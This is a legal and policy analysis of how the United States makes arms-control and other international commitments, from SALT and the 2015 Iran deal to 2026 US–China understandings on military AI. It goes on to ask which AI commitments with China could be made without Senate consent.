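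These examples support the general method better than they support its use to amend arms treaties. Only the Interim Agreement limited American weapons, and it did not change an earlier treaty. In the opinion's closest example, President Eisenhower gave up rights that the peace treaty with Japan gave the United States over some Japanese islands, and Congress implicitly approved this seven years later. But giving up a right is different from accepting a new limit on the country's forces. The Department described parts of its reasoning about Congress's war and defence powers only as "arguable".

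It also relied on the INF Treaty condition that allowed a statute to change a treaty's agreed interpretation. The Senate weakened that argument in 1997 by rewording the condition.

### The case for the Senate's exclusive role

Laurence Tribe, a Harvard law professor, argued in 1995 that Article II provides the only way to make a treaty. The argument starts from the text, which gives the power to the President and two-thirds of the senators present and mentions no role for the House. If ordinary majorities in both houses could approve the same agreement, a President could avoid the two-thirds requirement whenever he lacked the votes, and the requirement would protect a Senate minority only when the President chose to follow it.

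In 1972, Senator Clifford Case said the Constitution's framers meant agreements "on a matter of substance" to be treaties. In testimony held at the Ford Library, a witness opposing a bill on executive agreements replied that he could find no evidence for such a broad view.

On the other side, the legal scholars Myres McDougal and Asher Lans described treaties and agreements approved by Congress as "interchangeable instruments" in 1945. In a 1980 article on approving SALT agreements by joint resolution, Armen Vartian applied similar reasoning to arms control. He argued that Congress had almost unlimited power to legislate on arms control, and that this power was complete when combined with the President's authority as commander in chief.

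The case for interchangeability is strongest for subjects on which Congress has often approved agreements, such as trade. For arms limits, it rests mainly on the 1961 statute and the Interim Agreement. The statute is still good evidence because the Senate helped pass it, and it expressly allows legislation as an alternative to a treaty.

The courts may never settle what form an arms control agreement must take. When senators challenged President Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, four Supreme Court justices concluded in 1979 that the dispute was a political question for the other branches. If judges treated a dispute over an agreement's form the same way, senators would have to defend their role by withholding votes and funding.

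### Agreements Presidents made alone

Presidents have made smaller security agreements without a two-thirds Senate vote or a joint resolution. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the hotline, a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow for their leaders to use in a crisis. The Justice Department's opinion quotes Vartian, who lists it among several agreements made without Senate approval.

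The agreement on incidents at sea followed the same procedure. The two governments signed it in Moscow on 25 May 1972, the day before the SALT agreements, and it took effect at once. It set rules to keep the two navies' ships and aircraft from colliding and barred them from simulating attacks on each other. It did not limit the number of ships or weapons the navies could have, and the hotline agreement did not limit forces either, so neither needed the approval that the 1961 statute required for arms limits.

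Vartian also listed two unwritten understandings with Moscow, one to suspend nuclear tests between 1958 and 1961 and one to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit from 1963 to 1967. Both affected weapons, but they are weak precedents for a binding arms limit made by the President alone, because neither was set down in an agreement and a treaty replaced the second.

### The Senate's insistence in 2002

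Senators resisted when President George W. Bush seemed ready to extend this freedom to a large reduction in nuclear weapons. As talks with Russia on long-range warheads advanced, his administration left open the form of any agreement. In March 2002 Joseph Biden, the Democratic chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, and Jesse Helms, its senior Republican, wrote to Secretary of State Colin Powell that the agreement should come to the Senate as a treaty. They said that every significant arms control agreement of the previous 30 years had done so except SALT I.

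Bush submitted the Moscow Treaty to the Senate in June. The letter was probably not the only reason, since Russia had also insisted on a formal document. Still, the letter shows that Biden and Helms, who seldom agreed about arms control, both regarded the 1972 Interim Agreement as an exception rather than a standing alternative to a treaty.

### Sixty-seven senators or two majorities

With every seat filled and every member voting, the thresholds now compare as follows.

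| Requirement | Article II treaty | Joint resolution |
|---|---|---|
| House | No vote | 218 of 435 |
| Senate, to end a filibuster | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Senate, final vote | 67 of 100 | 51, or 50 with the Vice President |
| Senators needed to block it | 34 | 41 with a filibuster, otherwise 50 or 51 |

If opponents filibuster, a joint resolution needs 60 votes in the Senate, rather than the 67 a treaty needs when every senator votes, but it also needs a majority in the House. In 1972 it had no such advantage against a determined filibuster, because until 1975 cloture required two-thirds of the senators voting. Congress can prevent a filibuster of the resolution by passing a law in advance that limits debate, as it has done for trade agreements, but opponents can filibuster that law too.

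The House may be the harder chamber to win. If Obama had delayed New START until January 2011 and then sought a joint resolution, he would have needed a majority in a House that Republicans had just won. Unlike a treaty, an unfinished joint resolution also lapses at the end of the Congress.

Requiring only ordinary majorities would not have saved any of the 14 major arms treaties that went to a recorded vote. The only one that lost, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, received 48 votes, short of even a simple majority. The lower threshold might have helped agreements that Presidents kept from a vote because they expected to fall short of two-thirds. SALT II is the clearest candidate, since it could have had majority support, or even 60 votes, without reaching 67. Clinton's 1997 package on START II and missile defence is a weaker candidate, because he would have had to persuade a Republican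 majority in each house to approve limits on missile defence that many Republicans wanted to abolish.

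## The 2015 Iran nuclear deal, a political commitment that skipped the Senate

On 14 July 2015 Iran and six other countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, or Iran nuclear deal. Iran promised to limit its uranium enrichment and accept extensive inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. The deal was a political commitment, so President Obama did not need the Senate's consent to make it, and President Trump did not break a treaty when he left it in 2018.

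| Stage | Date | Days since conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | 14 July 2015 | 0 |
| Submission to Congress | 19 July 2015 | 5 |
| End of congressional review | 17 September 2015 | 65 |
| Formal adoption | 18 October 2015 | 96 |
| Implementation, when sanctions relief began | 16 January 2016 | 186 |
| US exit | 8 May 2018 | 1,029 |

The deal took ten days longer to reach implementation than the INF Treaty took to enter into force. Most of the period before implementation came after Congress had finished its review, while Iran removed centrifuges and shipped enriched uranium abroad and international inspectors verified these steps.

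### Why Obama chose a non-binding form

Two weeks after the deal was concluded, Secretary of State John Kerry told a House committee why it was not a treaty. He said he had spent years trying to get treaties through the Senate, and that it had become "physically impossible". Democrats and their allies held 46 seats, so with every senator voting, a treaty would have needed votes from at least 21 Republicans. None of the 54 Republicans supported the deal.

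The administration could also meet its commitments without new legislation. Congress had written waiver powers into the sanctions laws, and Obama used them. The deal did not limit American weapons, so the 1961 statute on arms limits did not apply.

The deal's text described each side's steps as "voluntary measures", and nobody signed it. The State Department argued that the deal's success depended on inspections and on the United States' ability to restore sanctions, not on its legal status. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which had some binding effects, such as ending earlier UN sanctions.

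In March 2015, before the talks had finished, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next President could revoke this kind of agreement "with the stroke of a pen".

### The review act

Congress responded with the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, known as INARA, which the Senate passed by 98 votes to 1 and the House by 400 to 25. Obama signed it in May 2015. The act covers any agreement related to Iran's nuclear programme that commits the United States to act, including a political commitment. The Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026) explains how it works:

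1. Within five days of reaching an agreement, the President must send Congress the text and all related documents. He must also certify that the agreement serves American non-proliferation goals, and the Secretary of State must assess whether the United States can verify it.
2. For the next 30 days, the President may not relieve Iran of sanctions that Congress has imposed by statute. In 2015 the period was 60 days, because the deal arrived in the summer.
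3. Congress may pass a joint resolution approving or disapproving the agreement. If it does neither, the President may grant the relief when the period ends.

A resolution of disapproval would have stopped Obama from providing the sanctions relief he had promised, though it would not have cancelled the deal itself. But he could veto the resolution, and Congress would then need two-thirds of each house to override him. Under INARA, the deal could therefore survive with the support of 34 senators, enough to sustain a veto, whereas a treaty would have needed 67.

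### How a minority saved the deal

The deal's supporters blocked the resolution of disapproval in the Senate, so the president did not have to veto it. On 10 September 2015, senators voted 58 to 42 to end debate on the resolution, with four Democrats joining all 54 Republicans. The motion needed 60 votes, so the Senate never voted on the resolution itself. Two more attempts to end debate failed, and the review period ended on 17 September.

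The House voted 269 to 162 against a resolution approving the deal. The vote had no legal effect because President Obama did not need Congress's approval, so he could carry out the deal even though majorities in both houses opposed it.

Critics called the deal a way around the Constitution. The objection is legally weak, because Congress itself had created both the waiver powers and the review procedure. It was more serious politically, because the deal began without majority support in Congress and every leading Republican candidate for President opposed it.

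### The exit in 2018

As Dawn reported during Trump's first term, INARA also required the President to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying with the deal. Trump certified this twice in 2017 and refused in October. His refusal gave Congress 60 days to restore sanctions by an accelerated procedure, but Congress did not use it.

On 8 May 2018 Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal. He restored the sanctions in two stages, finishing that November. He needed no vote in Congress, and the deal had no withdrawal clause requiring notice. International inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits.

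Some governments and lawyers argued that the US exit violated Resolution 2231. But the resolution only "calls upon" states to support the deal, and the United States reads that phrase as a request. Iran kept to the main limits for another year, then began to exceed them. Britain, France and Germany stayed in the deal until 2025, when they triggered the return of UN sanctions.

### What the executive must now tell Congress

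In 2015, INARA gave Congress a right to see the Iran deal, but Congress had no such right for most other political commitments. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the executive to report binding agreements that had not gone to the Senate as treaties. According to Bradley (2024), in *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements*, the executive interpreted the act as excluding non-binding agreements. Congress extended the act to some non-binding agreements in December 2022, effective September 2023.

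The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), updated on 22 September, sets out the current rules.

| Rule | Binding executive agreement | Non-binding instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Which ones Congress must receive | All | Only "qualifying" ones |
| When | Monthly, covering the previous month | Monthly, covering the previous month |
| When the public must see the text, with some exceptions | Within 120 days of entry into force | At least every 120 days |
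| Oral promises | Officials must put the substance in writing | Unclear |

A non-binding instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy. State Department regulations list factors to consider, such as its importance to relations with another country and whether it creates a new commitment or risk for the whole nation. An instrument also qualifies if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee asks about it in writing. In April 2025, for example, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee asked for the arrangements under which El Salvador was detaining people removed from the United States, and the State Department included the text in its report for May.

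The act exempts non-binding instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The exemption depends on the authority officials rely on, not on the subject, so the State Department might have to report a promise about military technology that the Defense Department could make without reporting. The Congressional Research Service notes that some scholars think the exemption covers a considerable number of instruments.

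The act also leaves a gap for oral promises. It requires officials to put oral "international agreements" in writing but has no such rule for non-binding instruments. The definition of a qualifying instrument is arguably broad enough to include oral ones, but courts often assume that Congress acts deliberately when it includes a requirement in one place and omits it in another. The regulations do not settle the question, which also affects any oral understanding with China on AI.

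Compliance with the act's reporting requirements has been poor for decades, and even full compliance would not give Congress a vote. Bradley and two colleagues examined reporting from 1989 to 2017 and found it often late and incomplete. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, made seven recommendations to the State Department, including more timely and complete reports. The publisher of Lawfare has sued the department for publishing texts late or not at all. On 31 August a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed, because the act gives the public a right to the information.

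### The Islamabad memorandum

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire began on 8 April. On 17 June, Trump and the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed the Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding, which Pakistan had mediated. It declared a permanent end to the fighting and committed both governments to reach a final deal within 60 days, unless they agreed to extend the talks. According to the text in *Shehbaz Sharif signs historic US–Iran MoU mediator* (Farooq, 2026), the United States also promised to lift its naval blockade within 30 days.

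In the memorandum, the two countries "undertake" and "commit" to do things, verbs also common in treaties. The State Department nevertheless reported it under the Case-Zablocki Act as a non-binding instrument. The department cited only the President's constitutional power to represent the country in foreign affairs as the legal authority for it, as it has for every non-binding instrument it has published.

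The White House sent Congress the text on 18 June. In *Why Hasn’t the Trump Administration Complied with the Law* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), two former State Department lawyers, Duncan Hollis and Orde Kittrie, found no sign that it had also sent the verification report and certification that INARA requires. Vice President JD Vance had said that the deal included "gentlemen's agreements", some of them oral, and Congress had apparently not received those either. The Treasury then issued a licence dated 21 June that suspended sanctions on Iranian oil, although INARA would have barred such relief until at least 18 July.

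The administration relied on a Justice Department opinion that it did not publish. Vance said officials were "quite confident" that they could lift the sanctions temporarily without Congress, according to Semafor's *Can the US waive sanctions on Iranian oil?* The argument was probably that the memorandum only arranged further talks. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called it "a template for further negotiations" in Jewish Insider's *Some senators say Iran deal can skip Congress — for now* (2026). On the day of the signing, before seeing the text, the Congressional Research Service had written that an agreement only to negotiate might fall outside INARA.

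But in the memorandum, according to Hollis and Kittrie, Iran also reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons, agreed to leave its nuclear programme unchanged during the talks, and accepted a minimum method for diluting its enriched uranium. Jack Goldsmith, a Justice Department official under George W. Bush, concluded in Executive Functions' *The President is Legally Barred from Waiving Iranian Sanctions* that INARA applied. An article in Just Security reached the same conclusion, even though it supported the diplomacy and regarded the law as a threat to it. The administration's position is hard to defend without the Justice Department's reasoning.

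Goldsmith also doubted that any institution would make the President comply, because few people would have standing to sue. Jonas and Davidson (2022) had already listed this problem among INARA's failures, under the heading "No Recourse in the Instance of a Lawless Executive".

### What Congress did about it

Congress held briefings and argued about INARA, but neither house appears to have voted on the memorandum. Administration officials briefed congressional leaders by telephone on 18 June, according to Iran International's *White House details US-Iran memorandum to Congress*. Jewish Insider's *Top Senate Republicans say they're in the dark about the U.S. deal* (2026) reported that John Thune, the Republican majority leader in the Senate, had said the deal's nuclear parts triggered a duty to inform Congress. Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat who helped draft INARA, thought the 60 votes needed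 to pass a resolution of disapproval would be hard to find.

Some Republicans wanted Congress to vote on a final deal so that it would last. James Lankford of Oklahoma said a vote was necessary "to solidify" a deal in the long term (Responsible Statecraft, *The law that could help Congress kill Trump's Iran deal*). Mike Rounds of South Dakota said lawmakers would have to vote if the two governments wanted more than "a political agreement" (The Spokesman-Review, *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say*).

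On 23 June the Senate agreed, by 50 votes to 48, to a House resolution directing Trump to end hostilities with Iran. A day later it rejected a similar measure 47 to 50, after Republican leaders argued that another rebuke could harm the negotiations (Alacaci (2026), *US Senate blocks resolution seeking to end US role in Iran conflict*). The White House ignored the first resolution, which had not gone to the President for signature, and called that procedure unconstitutional, Arutz Sheva reported. In September the Senate rejected another resolution by 50 votes to 49 (Zengerle (2026), *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers*).

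By then the memorandum had broken down. Three tankers came under attack in the Strait of Hormuz on 7 July, and the Treasury revoked the oil licence the same day, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026). The next day Trump said the ceasefire agreement was "over" (A&O Shearman, *The evolving landscape of Iran-related sanctions*, 2026). If the administration had observed INARA's 30-day wait, the licence would never have taken effect. In September Iranian officials spoke of reviving the memorandum, but in early December Trump said he no longer thought an agreement was necessary, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

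### Whether treaties last longer

Presidents have also left arms treaties without asking the Senate. The Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one. Courts avoided the question in the Taiwan case of 1979 and again in 2002, when a federal court dismissed a suit by House members over withdrawal from the ABM Treaty.

| Agreement | In effect for the United States | Time in effect | Notice the United States had to give |
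|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | October 1972 to June 2002 | 29 years, 8 months | 6 months |
| INF Treaty | June 1988 to August 2019 | 31 years, 2 months | 6 months |
| Open Skies Treaty | January 2002 to November 2020 | 18 years, 10 months | 6 months |
| Iran nuclear deal | January 2016 to May 2018 | 2 years, 4 months | None |
| Islamabad memorandum | June to July 2026 | 3 weeks | None |

George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty to build missile defences, which also ended Russia's commitment to START II. Trump left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, and he again cited Russian violations when he left the Open Skies Treaty. Congress had tried to slow the Open Skies withdrawal with a law requiring the administration to warn it 120 days before notifying the other parties. The administration did not comply, and the Justice Department called the requirement unconstitutional.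 Congress therefore had no more practical control over leaving a binding treaty than it had under INARA over sanctions relief in 2026.

The three treaties still lasted far longer than the two deals with Iran, but their legal form is only part of the reason. The Senate approved the ABM and INF treaties almost unanimously, whereas 58 senators opposed the 2015 deal. Presidents tend to use political commitments when they lack the votes for a treaty, so these commitments often start with powerful opponents. The Iran deal would not have lasted longer as a treaty, because the Senate would have rejected it.

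Research partly supports the claim that political commitments are fragile. In a 2019 study, *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Julian Nyarko found that American treaties lasted significantly longer than executive agreements. Both are legally binding, so the study does not measure political commitments directly, but it suggests that commitments that go through the Senate tend to last longer. Charles Lipson argued in a 1991 article, *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, that governments choose informal agreements partly because they are quicker to make and easier to change. Trump's officials likewise presented an easy exit as an advantage of the Islamabad memorandum, insisting that the United States could withdraw Iran's benefits at any time, according to JNS.

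Compliance is harder to compare. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that governments often comply with agreements because the agreements require little beyond what they would have done anyway. A high compliance rate may therefore reflect how modest the promises were more than their legal form. Researchers also lack a full record of American political commitments, because the executive did not have to report them systematically until 2023.

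Some non-binding arrangements have lasted for years, as the SALT II limits did, and the Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of voluntary guidelines on missile exports, has operated since 1987. Its members want to restrict those exports anyway, and each carries out the guidelines through its own national laws. Once Trump took office, the Iran deal had neither advantage, because he did not want what it offered and could end the American part by refusing to renew waivers.

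Political commitments are not always quick, either. Negotiators spent about 20 months on the 2015 deal after an interim agreement in November 2013, and Iran then needed months to carry out its first obligations. Making the deal non-binding meant Obama did not need the support of 67 senators, but it did not speed up the bargaining or the inspections. In 2026, when the United States needed only to issue a Treasury licence to carry out its side of the bargain, Iran received sanctions relief four days after the signing and lost it 16 days later.

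## What the United States and China have agreed on AI without the Senate, 2024–2026

Between November 2024 and November 2026, the United States and China reached four understandings on AI at meetings of their leaders. All four were political commitments, so neither President Biden nor President Trump needed the Senate's consent. The two governments never signed a joint text. Each published its own account, but in one case the only source for the agreement was a television interview with an American official.

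| Understanding | Form | Confirmation by the other side | Time from known proposal to announcement | Known action by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use, November 2024 | Separate summaries | Yes, in matching words | 198 days | It required no new body or procedure |
| Government talks on AI, May 2026 | Chinese press briefing | Not in the US fact sheet | Unknown | AI discussed at trade talks in September |
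| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Separate lists of results | Yes, with differences | About 5 days for the channel | No public sign that either had begun |
| Humans in major military decisions, November 2026 | Oral report by the US Treasury Secretary | No | Unknown | None |

### Human control over nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The White House said that they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's summary of the meeting included the same commitment. Both governments also said that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

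The United States had publicly asked for this promise on 2 May 2024, when Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, urged China and Russia to match a commitment that the United States, Britain and France had already made to leave decisions on nuclear use to humans. Twelve days later, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks devoted to AI, but issued no joint statement.

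The promise changed little for the United States, whose published nuclear policy had required human involvement in such decisions since 2022, but it gave Washington a public commitment from Beijing. The Lima wording covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either country could still let AI analyse signs of an incoming attack or recommend targets, and a leader with a few minutes to decide might have no way to check the software's output.

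### The talks agreed in Beijing

The Geneva meeting had no follow-up for more than two years (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Trump and Xi agreed to restart official talks when they met in Beijing in mid-May 2026, but only China announced this at the time. Answering a question at a daily briefing on 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

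The White House fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef, rare earths, Iran and North Korea but does not mention AI. The evidence for the agreement therefore came from a Chinese statement, although later events confirmed that the Trump administration intended to hold talks.

Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning the dialogue, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead in AI, citing the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries that month. This commentary was not Beijing's official position, but it suggests how differently the two sides might explain the same meeting to their own publics.

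The first AI discussions after Guo's announcement took place 124 days later, in New York on 20 September. Vice-Premier He Lifeng was there for trade talks with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussions in one sentence and does not list the topics.

### The dialogue and incident channel

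At those pre-summit talks, the United States proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security. Xi began a state visit to Washington three days later. Late on 25 September the White House announced that the two countries had established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and would set up a communication channel for incidents. Beijing did not comment immediately, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. It published its own list of results the next day.

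The American and Chinese accounts agree on the substance and differ in three details. The American wording below comes from *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese wording comes from *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

| Detail | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
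|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". Researchers normally use that term for systems far more capable than humans, and in that sense a channel for "SI incidents" would cover much less than one for AI incidents. The White House uses the two terms for the same technology, so the difference probably has no practical effect. The new term does show how an American account can overstate Chinese agreement. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept "AI" in its own list.

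China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had also agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). His ministry's list commits the two countries only to exchanging views and setting up the channel. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, as warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

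Neither government defined "incident." Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. A cyberattack by an AI system acting without instructions might count as an incident, but so might a failed safety test inside a company, which governments would be much less willing to report. Without a definition, each government can decide for itself whether it has anything to report.

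On 10 November Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. He said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). On 19 November the channel's details were still unsettled, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

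The two militaries moved faster on a separate memorandum on crisis communication. In September they agreed to conclude it as soon as possible, and a working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. The memorandum would not deal specifically with AI, but it could matter if an AI system caused a military incident.

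Beijing suspended a military channel with the United States in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore it, but they then made limited use of it. If they set up a channel for AI incidents, either side could also stop answering it during the kind of crisis it was meant to contain.

### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

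Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told the television network CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He gave the commitment in more than one form, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
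- AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The first promise would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the other two might not, because one strike is not necessarily a major action. Bessent did not say what "major" meant, and there is no text that defines it. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement.

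China has not publicly confirmed Bessent's account. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". His statement is compatible with Bessent's account but does not mention military decisions. The article presents it as Xi's own view, whereas it says that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship.

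The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* nevertheless presented the Chinese account as a pledge by both sides to cooperate more on AI. That interpretation goes further than the two governments' public statements, which support at most a shared general principle of human control and an American claim about how it applies to war.

Trump gave another description on 20 November, telling reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not say what the guardrails would cover or when officials would negotiate them. He may have meant the rule Bessent described, the September dialogue or something new. In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails, and at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he opposed any "globalist regulation"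 of AI. Guardrails that only the two countries adopt could be consistent with opposing such regulation.

It is unclear when either side first proposed the military understanding. The closest public precursor is a speech on 10 November, in which Bessent said he hoped to discuss how to keep "human judgment firmly in command" of AI. He was speaking about AI in general, and the reported remarks did not mention a rule for military operations.

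If Bessent's account is accurate, the Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the Lima commitment, because most military operations do not involve nuclear weapons. But it is weaker in two ways. Only one government has described it, whereas both published the Lima commitment. Its standard is also human involvement rather than human control, and an officer who approves hundreds of machine recommendations an hour is involved in each decision but may not control any of them.

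Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, raised a similar concern with VOA. He supported the principle but said commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's advice unless governments clearly defined which decisions humans must make. He added that China's military wants AI partly to make decisions faster than its opponents. A rule that slows those decisions would therefore reduce the advantage China's military hopes to gain.

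### The multilateral declaration on military AI

The United States had already made more detailed promises on military AI alongside other countries. In February 2023 it proposed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and that November it published a revised text with the first group of supporting governments. More than 50 countries, not including China, had endorsed it by late 2024. The State Department reported the declaration to Congress as a non-binding instrument.

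Governments that endorse the declaration say they should, among other things:

- review the legality of military AI systems
- have senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences
- train the people who use or approve the systems
- test the systems throughout their working lives
- be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

These measures show more clearly what human control would involve than anything the American and Chinese leaders have announced. Training, for instance, addresses Liao's worry about commanders who trust a machine too readily. Supporting governments held their first full meeting in March 2024 and set up working groups to discuss how to carry out the measures.

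The February draft also called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The United States dropped that clause from the final text. It was broader than the Lima commitment or any other public American commitment with China, because it would have covered the analysis and advice that lead up to a decision as well as the decision itself.

China, the country whose military AI most concerns the United States, has joined the bilateral understandings, which contain very little, but not the declaration, which has a detailed public text. China could strengthen the understandings by accepting some of the declaration's measures, such as those on testing or deactivation, without having to endorse a document that the United States wrote.

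### Plans for the Miami summit

Trump and Xi planned to meet for a fourth time in 2026 at the December G20 summit at Trump's Doral resort in Miami. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* mentions the meeting but no AI agreement prepared for it. The G20 was an unlikely place for one because the United States had asked the group not to govern AI.

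After the leaders' earlier meetings, officials still had to define the incident channel and decide what the "joint guardrails" would be. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the November round of the AI dialogue had taken place. They may have counted the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue.

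CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that analysts valued the September arrangements because working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. That benefit depends on the groups meeting regularly.

### Limits, verification and consequences

Neither the four understandings nor the multilateral declaration limits the development of AI. The understandings do not cap computing power, model capabilities, or the number of AI-equipped weapons either country may build. Two of them concern who makes certain decisions, and the other two concern communication.

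The United States restricts Chinese AI development unilaterally, through export controls. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American companies needed to keep their lead. The Trump administration evidently saw no conflict between agreeing with China on human control and trying to slow its AI development.

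The understandings also contain no means of verification. The SALT I agreements could rely on satellites because missile silos are visible from above. Satellites cannot show whether a human approved an attack, because that depends on software and military procedures. Even an inspector with access to a weapon might learn only that it could be set to wait for approval, and its owner could change the setting after the inspector left. Records of individual decisions would be better evidence, but they would reveal how each military plans and fights.

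Finally, neither government has set out any consequence for a breach. Under the Iran nuclear deal, each side had something to withhold if the other broke its promises, but the AI understandings give neither side that leverage. If China launched a major operation without human approval, the United States could protest, stop the dialogue or tighten its export controls, but it could do any of these without an understanding. It would also struggle to show that China had broken the Shenzhen commitment, which Beijing has never publicly said it made.

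## Which US–China AI commitments could skip the Senate

The US and China could agree to set up a hotline for AI incidents, keep humans in control of major military decisions, or exchange AI testing methods without a Senate vote. A verified cap on training advanced models could also avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote, but it would still need legislation from Congress, because no existing law clearly lets the government stop private companies from training models.

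| Hypothetical deal | Simplest lawful form | New US statute needed | Chinese procedure | Months from signature to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | Political commitment or sole executive agreement | No | Approval or filing within the government | 2–7 |
| Human control of nuclear and major military decisions | Political commitment | No | None | 0–6 |
| Shared testing standards | Political commitment | Only if testing is compulsory | Cabinet approval if binding | 3–12, or 12–36 if compulsory |
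| Verified cap or pause on frontier training | Congressional-executive agreement | Yes | Ratification by the legislature's Standing Committee | 12–48, or never |

The months are estimates based on earlier agreements. For a political commitment, they run from the announcement.

### What US law settles

The President can make political commitments alone, and the Supreme Court has accepted that he can make some binding executive agreements alone too. His power is weakest when he acts against a statute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Scope of the President's Article II Foreign Policy Authorities* (2025), the Court appears to have upheld such an action only once, in a 2015 case about recognising foreign states.

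A President who acted alone to accept a binding and militarily significant limit on American weapons would be in that weak position, because the 1961 statute on arms limits requires a treaty or new legislation for such a limit. No court has decided whether AI is an "armament" under that statute. The term probably covers a drone that uses AI to choose targets but not a commercial model owned by a private laboratory. A model built for the armed forces is harder to classify.

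Even a treaty that the Senate has approved does not automatically bind American companies. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the President could not by himself give a treaty the force of domestic law when the Senate had consented to it without providing for that force. In 1952 the Court also struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, which he had ordered during the Korean War without authorisation from Congress.

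One precedent favors the President. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld an executive agreement with Iran that ended American companies' lawsuits against the Iranian government, partly because Congress had long accepted such settlements. Congress has no similar history of letting Presidents order companies to stop research, so the case probably would not support a pause on AI training.

### What Chinese law requires

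Under China's 1990 law on concluding treaties, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify "treaties and important agreements". The committee has about 170 members and acts for the legislature between its annual sessions. Agreements that need its ratification include political treaties, agreements that conflict with Chinese law, and any agreement that the parties make subject to ratification. The State Council, China's cabinet, approves some less important agreements. For the rest, the department that signed the agreement only has to file it with the State Council.

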